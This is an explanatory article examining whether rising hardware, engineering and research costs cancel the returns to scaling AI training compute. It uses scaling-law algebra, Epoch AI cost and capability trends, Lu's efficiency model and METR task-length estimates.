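# Do Rising Engineering Costs Cancel the Returns to Scale in AI Training?

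## What is the claim that rising costs cancel the returns to scale?

Companies that build large AI models have improved them largely by spending more on training, using more chips for longer and on more data. The returns to scale are the improvements in the models that companies get when they multiply all of these inputs. Since 2020, the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Some people conclude from growth like this that the increasing difficulty of larger training runs cancels the benefits of their size. Others think that cheaper chips, better methods and more valuable models keep larger runs worthwhile. Much of the disagreement arises because people are counting different things.

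### What goes into a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Before training, these numbers are random and the model predicts text badly. During a training run, the computer gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters so that the guess would have been slightly better. The computer repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model's average prediction error is called its loss. Developers call this first stage of training pre-training, and follow it with post-training, which refines the model for particular uses.

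Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

People who talk about adding "capacity" to a run may mean any of four things. They may mean chips, or more exactly accelerators: processors such as GPUs and TPUs that manufacturers build for this kind of arithmetic. They may mean parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion of them, of which 55 billion take part in processing any one token. They may mean data, the number of tokens the model trains on. Or they may mean training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.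 (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed: operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the pair to a stock and a flow.)

As a rule of thumb, a training run takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Ten thousand accelerators that each sustain half a quadrillion operations per second would finish in two weeks. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some eighty times as much. Training compute has become the usual measure of scale because it combines chips, time, model size and data in one number. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the European Union's AI Act, examines it as a stand-in for a model's capabilities.

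In economics, returns to scale describe how output changes when every input grows by the same proportion. If all inputs double, output may double (constant returns), more than double (increasing returns) or less than double (decreasing returns). Diminishing returns, by contrast, describe what happens when one input grows and the rest stay fixed. A developer who buys ten times the chips but has no new data faces diminishing returns, but we can infer little from that alone about what would happen if data, model and cluster all grew together.

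If gains rise with spending but less than proportionally, rising costs cancel only part of the returns to scale. The cancellation is full only when further spending buys no gain worth its cost. Evidence for partial cancellation is plentiful, and writers sometimes present it as evidence for full cancellation.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Adding capacity to a training run brings large gains in what the resulting model can do.
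2. Each further increment of capacity is harder to engineer than the one before. More parts have to work together, more of them fail, and more power and data have to come from somewhere.
3. If the difficulty grows as fast as the gains, the added cost uses up the added benefit and scaling stops paying.
4. Improvements in efficiency, from cheaper chips to better training methods, lower the cost of each increment. They may or may not come fast enough to prevent step 3.

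Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and a good deal of engineering experience supports the second. The third is a conditional, and the whole argument depends on whether its condition is true. Establishing that requires both rates of growth, in comparable units. Evidence that costs rise, even steeply, is not enough.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made an early and more general version of the claim. It argued against the idea that an AI could improve itself explosively and did not focus on the cost of the next training run, but its reasoning is similar. It held that nothing grows exponentially for ever, and that AI would "quite soon" meet limits in compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world, any one of which would be enough to slow the growth.

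The argument doesn't show when returns will flatten, and they could do so far above the present level. One commenter also expected an S-shaped curve, but one that levels off well beyond human ability. In the replies, the author conceded that the section on algorithms was the weakest, since the human brain runs on 12 watts and large efficiency gains must therefore be possible. General arguments about limits are probably right in the long run, but they don't help someone decide whether to pay for a training run ten times larger next year.

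### One more chip, one more doubling, one more point

Each accelerator a developer adds to a cluster costs about as much as the one before it, but it may add less useful work. The chips in a large training run work in lockstep, so a single fault can stop the whole run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations of very large clusters in which each chip is assumed to be interrupted once a year on average. In a cluster of 1.2 million chips, that means an interruption occurs about every 26 seconds. With the chips in two semi-independent groups, the cluster spends 70% of its time on useful work. At 2.4 million chips the share drops to 54%, so doubling the chips yields only about 54% more work. With sixteen groups, the shares are 93% and 86%, and the same doubling yields about 85% more work. Because the failure rate is assumed rather than measured on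 a real cluster, the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap between the two designs. Returns per added chip fall in both designs but stay well above zero.

Suppose a training run costs $1 million and the price of computing never changes. The first doubling of compute adds $1 million to the bill, the second $2 million, the third $4 million, and the tenth $512 million. The added cost grows exponentially because each doubling adds twice as much compute as the one before, even though the price per unit stays the same. People in this debate often point out that each further doubling costs exponentially more, but that doesn't by itself show whether scaling pays, because it would be just as true if every doubling of compute doubled revenue.

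In practice, computing has become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year while the cost of a run has grown 3.5-fold, which means the cost per operation has fallen by roughly 30% a year. At those rates, each doubling of training compute has multiplied the cost of a run by about 1.7 instead of 2.

The third way to count is in points of capability, and the shape of this curve has to be measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has climbed in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem in explicit steps before they answer. For non-reasoning models, the pace was 6 points a year. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so at 14 points a year,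 each point came with a cost increase of about 9%. At 6 points a year, the increase would be about 23%.

These figures are rough. The cost trend and the ECI trend cover different periods, and better methods produced part of the gain, so 9% can't be taken as the cost of gaining a point through scale alone. But the figures still show that the cost per point can differ greatly for the same growth in spending, depending on what else developers have learned to do.

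A model with 160 points can't be called twice as capable as a model with 80, because the index has no natural zero. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether capability rises in proportion to spending until someone converts the points into a quantity that can meaningfully be doubled, such as money or hours of work done.

### Kinds of cost, kinds of gain

"Cost" covers at least three kinds of spending, which grow differently. The most visible is spending on hardware and power. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data center, which draws roughly as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. The AI developer Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all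 of 2023. Hardware and power costs grow roughly in proportion to capacity, minus any savings from chipmakers lowering the price of a computation.

The engineering needed to make the parts work together adds to the cost. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that when the team behind Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, expanded training from 16 server nodes to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second. The engineers had to retune how the software divided the model among the chips to recover the speed. A separate data-loading bottleneck made startup take more than eight hours.

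Larger clusters also have to cope with hardware faults. Above 100,000 accelerators, network parts are almost certain to fail, according to *MCCL* (2026), and some faulty parts slow down rather than stop, which makes them harder to find. Chips can also return wrong answers without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed six unplanned interruptions on such errors during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, and that Google estimated one such error every week or two while training Gemini.

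All this supports the second step of the argument. It supports the third less than one might think because, unlike with chips, a team that has solved an engineering problem at one scale can reuse the solution on every later run at that scale, so the engineering cost is large for the first run and smaller for later ones.

The remaining cost is research, including the computing power for the many experiments developers run before they commit to a final training run. Epoch AI's analysis of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai separates what each company spent on research and development compute from what it spent on final runs. A better method lowers the cost of every later run. But if better methods become harder to find, research costs rise even while each run looks more efficient.

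A developer can measure the gain from scale as lower loss (prediction error), greater capability or economic value. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its training compute, are best established for loss, but customers don't pay for lower loss in itself. A small drop in loss may or may not let a model do something new, and a new ability may be worth very little or a great deal. For example, if a chatbot gets nine steps of a ten-step job right, someone still has to check all ten, whereas a chatbot that gets all ten right can take over the job. Loss can therefore level off while capability keeps improving, and capability can level off while revenue keeps growing. Capability can also keep improving without raising revenue, if customers will not pay for more of it.

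### The main positions

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws show poor but predictable returns. On Ord's reading of the original formula, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Ord considers progress impressive over time but not per dollar, and allows that financial returns could scale well even where technical measures do not.

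Tim Dettmers, known for methods of running models in less memory, is more pessimistic. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers grants that scaling works but argues that exponential improvement in GPUs no longer offsets the exponential growth in resources that scaling requires. Dettmers estimated in December 2025 that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. According to the summary on Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers use current chips so badly that better software and hardware design could yield another factor of ten.

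Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that scaling can continue as long as efficiency keeps doubling, but becomes steadily more burdensome if the doublings stop. The scaling law gives the amount of computation an improvement needs, but not the time, power, hardware and engineering effort that computation requires.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model returns to compute that diminish so much that developers with small budgets end up close to the leaders in capability, even when the leaders' budgets grow exponentially faster. Their result assumes that models keep learning to predict the next token from a fixed body of text. This limits how far the result applies, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, according to the *International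 AI Safety Report 2026*.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues that the value of AI grows faster than its cost. In *Three Observations* (2025), he writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into it, which means that each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the cost. Ord's complaint is nearly the same, but Altman adds that the social and economic value of each gain grows faster than exponentially, and so he sees no reason for investment to stop. The post cites a 150-fold drop in the price per token between early 2023 and mid-2024 to support its claim that AI prices are falling, but it does not measure value, and Altman runs a company that depends on investors' confidence. Ord and Altman could agree on all the technical trends and still disagree about whether the next training run is worth paying for.

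## When do exponential costs cancel exponential gains?

If cost and gain grow at the same rate, the gain per dollar stays constant, so a developer who found the last enlargement worthwhile should find the next one worthwhile too. The third step of the argument, which holds that scaling stops paying off once difficulty grows as fast as the gains, is therefore not quite right. Gain per dollar falls only if cost grows faster than gain, and even then many more enlargements may be worth their cost.

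### Two growth rates, one exponent

Suppose a developer enlarges its training runs in steps, and each step multiplies the gain by one fixed factor and the cost by another. After n steps, the gain G and the cost K, as multiples of their starting values, are

G = e^(an) and K = e^(bn)

Here a and b are growth rates per step, and e is about 2.718. A gain that doubles at each step has a = ln 2, or about 0.69.

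To find out what money buys, we eliminate n. The equation for cost gives n = (ln K)/b, and putting that into the equation for gain leaves

G = K^(a/b)

The gain is a power of the cost, and the exponent is the gain's growth rate divided by the cost's. The size of a step doesn't affect this ratio, because halving the step would halve both a and b.

Power laws often arise this way. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of random typing, where the number of possible words rises exponentially with length and the frequency of each word falls exponentially with length. Eliminating length from the two relationships gives a power law for word frequencies. The predicted exponent roughly matches real text, but the lengths of the words in *Moby Dick* don't follow the assumed exponential, so a power law that fits well is weak evidence that two exponentials produced it.

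If a is greater than b, the exponent is above one and ten times the money buys more than ten times the gain. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes how this could happen in AI. A company with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its model, which doubles output. It can also train a better model, which gets more output from each operation. Total output then more than doubles, provided the extra supply doesn't push prices down. The gain here is economic output, whose exponent can be above one even if the exponent for loss is far below one.

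If a equals b, gain rises in proportion to cost.

If a is less than b, rising costs partly cancel the gains, so each extra dollar still adds something, but less than the dollar before. For example, if each step doubles the gain and triples the cost, the gain grows as the cost raised to the power ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. Ten times the money then buys about 4.3 times the gain, and a thousand times the money buys about 78 times the gain.

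Whether costs fully cancel gains depends on more than the exponent, because the two must be compared in the same unit. Suppose that in the toy example the first run costs $1 million and produces a model worth $10 million.

| Steps taken | Cost of run ($m) | Value of model ($m) | Cost added by this step ($m) | Value added by this step ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
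| 2 | 9 | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 80 | 18 | 40 |
| 4 | 81 | 160 | 54 | 80 |
| 5 | 243 | 320 | 162 | 160 |
| 6 | 729 | 640 | 486 | 320 |

The fifth step adds $162 million of cost and $160 million of value, so a developer should stop after the fourth. A developer who took the fifth step would still make money on the run as a whole, which could hide the mistake for a while. Suppose the first model is worth $100 million instead. The exponent is still 0.63, but the last worthwhile step is the tenth, when the run costs $59 billion. Whenever a is less than b, full cancellation eventually occurs if nothing else changes, but the exponent alone isn't enough to determine whether it is near.

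### When each step adds a constant amount

Returns can also diminish faster than any power law. Suppose each step still multiplies the cost but only adds a fixed amount c to the gain, so that G = cn. Eliminating n now gives

G = (c/b) ln K

If each step adds ten points on some test and triples the cost, a tenfold increase in spending buys 21 points, whether spending goes from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion.

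Altman describes this relation in *Three Observations*. In the essay for Forethought, Ord finds it in a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rises in a straight line, but only because the chart shows compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord points out that when linear gains require exponential resources, computer scientists usually take it as a sign that the problem is intractable, at least by the method in use.

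If the model's dollar value doubles with every ten-point gain, the logarithmic curve in points becomes a power law in dollars, with the toy example's exponent of 0.63. If the value more than triples with each gain, the exponent rises above one.

### Returns per dollar and progress per year

So far, the price of each step has stood still. Now let better chips and better methods cut the cost of reaching any given step at a rate g, so that after t years step n costs e^(bn − gt). Let the developer's budget grow at a rate h, so that it stands at e^(ht). The developer can afford the step at which the two are equal, where bn − gt = ht. That gives

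n(t) = (g + h)t / b

The number of steps per year is (g + h)/b, which stays constant as long as g + h does, even if returns per dollar are poor. The gain then grows exponentially over time if each step multiplies it by a constant factor, and linearly if each step adds a constant amount. The Epoch Capabilities Index has grown linearly since late 2024.

In the toy example, if the budget is flat and costs halve every year, the developer advances 0.63 of a step a year and the gain is multiplied by about 1.55 each year. If costs stay constant and the budget triples every year, the developer advances one full step a year and the gain doubles each year. If costs halve and the budget triples every year, the gain is multiplied by 3.1 each year.

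In each of these cases, spending ten times as much on any given day buys 4.3 times the gain. Efficiency makes every step cheaper, but each step still costs three times as much as the one before. Ord makes this point about algorithmic progress in the Forethought essay. If higher quality took exponentially more compute before a year of algorithmic improvements, it still does afterwards, with a smaller constant factor. Gains plotted over time can therefore show steady exponential growth even though gains plotted against spending show diminishing returns.

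The two views meet in the question of whether the gain per dollar falls from one year to the next. The gain grows at a rate of a(g + h)/b and the budget at h, so gains keep pace with spending if

a(g + h)/b ≥ h

When a is less than b, h can therefore be at most ag/(b − a). In the toy example, halving costs every year supports budgets that grow up to 3.3-fold a year. Above that rate, each dollar buys less gain than a dollar did the year before, even though total gains are rising faster than ever. This limit quantifies the fourth step of the argument, which is about efficiency. Efficiency has to offset only part of the rise in cost per step, because the gain from the step offsets the rest.

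Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which corresponds to an h of about 1.25. It also estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would contribute about 0.40 to g, not counting any savings from better training methods.

This assumes that difficulty grows exponentially and no faster. Suppose instead that the first step triples the cost, the second multiplies it by nine, the third by 27, and so on, while budgets and efficiency together triple the developer's purchasing power every year. The first step takes one year, the second takes two more, the third another three, and the tenth takes ten. Progress slows even though budgets and efficiency are growing as fast as before. A change in b alone could therefore slow capability growth, and someone who watched only spending and chip prices would miss it.

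### Lu's model with a fixed resource budget

Lu's 2026 paper on repeated efficiency doublings applies similar reasoning to an actual scaling law. It begins with what "compute" means in such a law. Lu reads it as *logical compute*: the work that a model's design implies, counted as though every parameter took part in processing every token and the chips did all the arithmetic at one level of precision. The physical burden is the power and time that a developer spends to get this work done:

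power × time = logical compute / efficiency

Power multiplied by time is energy, so efficiency here means logical operations per joule. Lu treats it as the product of four factors. Silicon efficiency covers the energy that chips and memory use. Numerical efficiency comes from arithmetic with fewer digits. Architectural efficiency comes from designs that, for example, route each token through only part of the model. Systems efficiency comes from software that keeps the chips busy and lets them communicate while they calculate. Improving each factor by 19% would double overall efficiency. Lu calls the split a heuristic because the factors affect one another. Lower precision, for instance, also changes how much data the chips must exchange.

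Separating logical compute from efficiency makes it easier to tell whether the scaling law or the engineering has improved. If a developer switches to lower precision and reaches the same loss with half the energy, efficiency has doubled and logical compute hasn't changed. Counting the operations the chips actually perform would mix this saving into the scaling law.

Lu then supposes that the developer spends the same physical resources every year while efficiency doubles d times a year. (Lu writes this rate as β.) Compute accumulates, and after t years the total, as a multiple of the starting amount, is

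C(t)/C(0) = 1 + (2^(dt) − 1)/(d ln 2)

With no efficiency growth, the right-hand side becomes 1 + t, because each year adds the same amount again. Scaling laws usually include a floor, a level of loss that no amount of compute can remove. The excess loss is the part above the floor, and it falls as compute raised to the power −κ, where κ is the scaling exponent. As a share of its starting value, the excess loss after t years is

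X(t) = [1 + (2^(dt) − 1)/(d ln 2)]^(−κ)

Lu sets κ at 0.063 and compares no efficiency growth with two positive rates. One is 0.5 doublings a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years. The other is 0.75, from an estimate that algorithms for image recognition doubled in efficiency every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. After ten years the formula gives these results, with the last column showing what happens if only the latest year's compute counts:

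| Efficiency doublings a year | Accumulated compute (start = 1) | Excess loss remaining | Excess loss remaining, latest year's compute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 86% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 347 | 69% | 72% |

The rows differ much more in compute than in loss because the exponent is only 0.063. Ten times the compute removes about 14% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times the compute. Without efficiency growth, the excess loss falls by 4.3% in the first year but by only 0.6% in the tenth. With efficiency growth of 0.5 doublings a year, it still falls by 2.2% in the tenth year and will keep falling at about that rate.

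The last column matters because Lu's formula adds up the compute from every year as though all of it went into one model. A model trained from scratch gets no direct benefit from the compute used to train its predecessors. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025), which presents an earlier version of Lu's mathematical model, treats the curve as a roadmap across successive projects that build on each other's work. Real projects partly do this, so the truth probably lies between the two columns.

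The earlier paper also gives a more extreme example of training without efficiency growth, using an exponent of 0.048 and no floor. Reducing the loss to 68% of its starting value would require either running an unchanged cluster for about 3,000 years or using one about 3,000 times as large. Efficiency growth of half a doubling a year cuts the time to about 20 years, and two doublings a year cut it to about six.

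The formula behind Lu's case for repeated efficiency doublings assumes a constant resource budget (h = 0 in the notation above). But training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings a year, which is faster than either of the efficiency rates in the table. While that growth lasts, scaling can continue without any efficiency gains, though at a rapidly rising cost. Lu allows that larger clusters and power budgets can supply part of the progress, but once budgets stop growing, further scaling requires efficiency doublings.

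### Are the rates independent, and will they last?

The algebra takes a, b, g and h as given, but their values have to be measured. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that g and h are independent, so that a developer's costs would fall just as fast if it froze its budget.

Other industries have run into the same difficulty. Since a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, engineers have observed that the unit cost of many products falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. Another explanation is that costs fall exponentially with time, regardless of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) compared forecasts based on the two explanations for 51 products and technologies and found that they performed about equally well. Both predict the same curve when production grows exponentially, as it mostly did. Only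 large fluctuations in production would have clearly distinguished them. Spending on AI training and the efficiency of training have also risen together, so we can't tell from past trends alone what would happen to efficiency if spending stopped growing.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case where efficiency depends on scale. They assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, that compute limits these experiments, and that ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency grows in the long run at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore slows AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

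They measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon would grow at half its former rate. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they move the arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. In the toy example, a flat budget gave gains of 1.55 times a year. If all of those gains came from algorithms, and algorithmic progress depended on growing compute in this way, growth would fade towards zero.

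The model assumes that researchers' labour, human or artificial, doesn't limit progress. As the paper states, this rules out a runaway improvement in software on a fixed stock of chips. But if AI systems can do much of the research themselves, g could rise while h stays at zero.

There is also reason to doubt that h will stay constant. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) observes that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain and soon impossible, though it reported no sign of a slowdown at the time. If the cost of a run grows 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion run today would be followed by a $525 billion run in five years. When budgets level off, progress in the simple model drops from (g + h)/b steps a year to a steady g/b.

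Developers might instead pay for each run out of what earlier runs earned. Growth would then follow an equation that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses for AI systems that improve AI, in which a quantity increases at a rate proportional to that quantity raised to a power r. Growth is exponential when r equals one and slower than exponential when r is below one. When r is above one, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, so in practice something outside the equation must limit it. For a developer that reinvests everything, r is the ratio a/b. In the toy example, investment would grow without limit, roughly as time to the power 2.7, but by a smaller percentage each year.

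Ord adds that improvement comes in rounds, each of which takes time, a constraint that smooth equations obscure. If the rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each round. Spending more doesn't remove this limit. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a developer that waits for the results of one such cluster before ordering the next needs at least that long for each round.

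Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on a similar threshold of one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) holds chips and human researchers fixed and estimates how many times AI progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above one, each round of research produces more than enough progress to sustain the next. It must be above one for both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research AI gets from each unit of compute. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations. Most of the resolvable uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

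## How much capability does more training compute buy?

The algebra above assumed a gain from each larger training run, which researchers have measured most carefully as a reduction in loss. Ten times the training compute lowers loss by roughly 4% to 11%, depending on the formula and the size of the model. Yet within two families of models, a tenfold increase in compute nearly tripled the length of the tasks they could complete. Much of the dispute over scaling comes from the difference between these two results.

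### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law for training compute usually has the form

L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. As in Lu's model, E is the floor and the scaling exponent κ sets how fast the loss falls toward it as compute grows. The constant K sets how far above the floor the loss is when compute is small, and is unrelated to the K used earlier for cost.

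To calculate the loss, researchers average the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then drop the minus sign. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody could always guess, for example, whether a writer would choose "big" or "large".

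In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and plotted their loss against compute, data and number of parameters. The points fell close to straight lines when both axes were logarithmic, which indicates a power law. Their formula for compute had no floor (E = 0) and an exponent of 0.050.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They trained models with anything from under 100 million to more than 10 billion parameters, and fitted

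L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The floor is 1.69. A developer who divides every budget in the best way shrinks both fractions together, and the exponent for compute then works out at (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

### Does halving the loss take a million times the compute?

Ord's figure of a million comes from the 2020 exponent. If the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), halving it means multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or 1,048,576. This matches the 2020 chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises by six orders of magnitude. By the same calculation, halving the loss would take about 2,000 times as much data for a developer limited only by data, and about 8,000 times as many parameters for a developer limited only by model size. In the Forethought essay, Ord defines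 accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy, while computer scientists seldom meet a power above 3 in problems they regard as tractable.

The arithmetic is right for a formula without a floor, but the result changes if there is a level of loss that no amount of compute can get below. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula gives it a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is above the floor. No amount of compute could halve the loss to 0.97, because the floor is 1.69. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.86, which reduces the total by 4% and the part above the floor by 30%.

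| Formula | What shrinks | Exponent | Effect of ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | 0.050 | −11% | about 1,000,000× |
| Lu's assumption | Excess over floor | 0.063 | −14% | about 60,000× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Excess over floor | 0.15 | −30% | about 90× |

Ord notes that the compute curve Hoffmann and colleagues drew in 2022 bends on logarithmic axes instead of running straight, and concludes that scaling is even worse than a power law. But a floor on the loss produces the same bend, even when the excess above the floor keeps falling by the same share for every tenfold increase in compute.

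However, researchers have only inferred the floor from the shape of the curve. A slightly lower floor would mean a larger excess and a smaller exponent, so the ninety in the table is less certain than it looks. Even taken at face value, an exponent of 0.15 is far below one, so Ord's conclusion that returns diminish steeply still holds. But the factor of a million is not a sound measure of how hard it is to learn what remains.

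### Equal steps in loss, unequal steps in ability

Halving the loss is an odd target, because loss is already a logarithm. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%. The same improvement therefore looks much larger in probability than in loss, and there is no special reason to prefer either unit as a measure of ability.

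GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 illustrate the problem. Each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, according to the Forethought essay, which by the 2020 formula should lower the loss by only 19% or so. Ord nevertheless calls the leaps between them very perceptible. (Ord's complaint is that one would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources.)

Small improvements in prediction could matter so much because each step of a long job is another chance to fail. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.5%, it has an even chance of getting through 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job it can do, but the formula for loss doesn't predict when the error rate on any particular job will halve. This is only an illustration, because real mistakes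 aren't independent and good agents notice and repair some of them.

The blog post *General capability* argues that no available measure provides a trustworthy scale for capability. It compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't measure it. It compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to IQ. The size of the steps on the IQ scale depends on the designers' statistical assumptions, so going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130.

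In late 2026, OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices, broke from their earlier trend, while the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, relays a hypothesis from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that models may differ in how much use they make of additional output tokens. Perplexity tests one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model write at length before answering. METR published the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

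### Why the ECI trend doesn't give the return to compute

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Dividing the ECI's annual growth by 0.7 gives a naive estimate of the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. For non-reasoning models, 6 points a year becomes about 9 points per tenfold increase. For the period since reasoning models arrived, 14 points a year becomes 20.

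The two answers differ by more than a factor of two, but training compute grows at the same rate in both on Epoch AI's long-run trend, so something else must have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists three changes that happened within a few months. Developers began using much more inference compute, the computation a model performs while answering. They made heavier use of reinforcement learning after pre-training. And models began to write out their reasoning before answering. Better training methods also raised the scores in both periods.

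Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's data have the same pre-training but different scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, was made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model and scored 140. GPT-5.5 scored 159, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer, scored 162.

A fairer way to isolate compute is to compare models of different sizes from one family, since their developer used nearly the same methods for all of them. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes:

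| Model | Training compute (8B = 1) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 115.4 | 104–121 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8 | 125.5 | 120–127 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 129.0 | 125–131 |

The average gain is about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a smaller gain on the second step than on the first. The intervals are wide enough that the slowdown could be partly noise. Meta also trained all three models on the same text, so the comparison shows diminishing returns to model size alone and probably understates the gain from a balanced increase in size and data.

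If a tenfold increase in training compute also added 8 points at the frontier, fivefold annual growth in compute would add 5 to 6 points a year, or about 40% of the pace of improvement since September 2024.

The faster pace may not extend to all capabilities. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability by fitting several kinds of curve to the earlier results and checking which one best predicted the later ones. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics tests, with progress among reasoning models two to three times as fast. It did not speed up on an index built from WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. *General capability*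 adds that benchmark designers choose their tests with current models in mind, so the speed-up in both the ECI and task length could come from a shared measurement error.

### The length of tasks

Task length is at least measured in hours, so doubling it has a clear meaning. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the time a human needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs.

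Whitfill and colleagues used this measure to estimate the return to compute directly. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, estimating most of the time horizons from other benchmark scores. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, and doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. If the price of computing stays fixed, the exponent equals the ratio a/b from the previous section. It is below one, so rising costs partly cancel the gain, but it is nine times the exponent in Ord's calculation.

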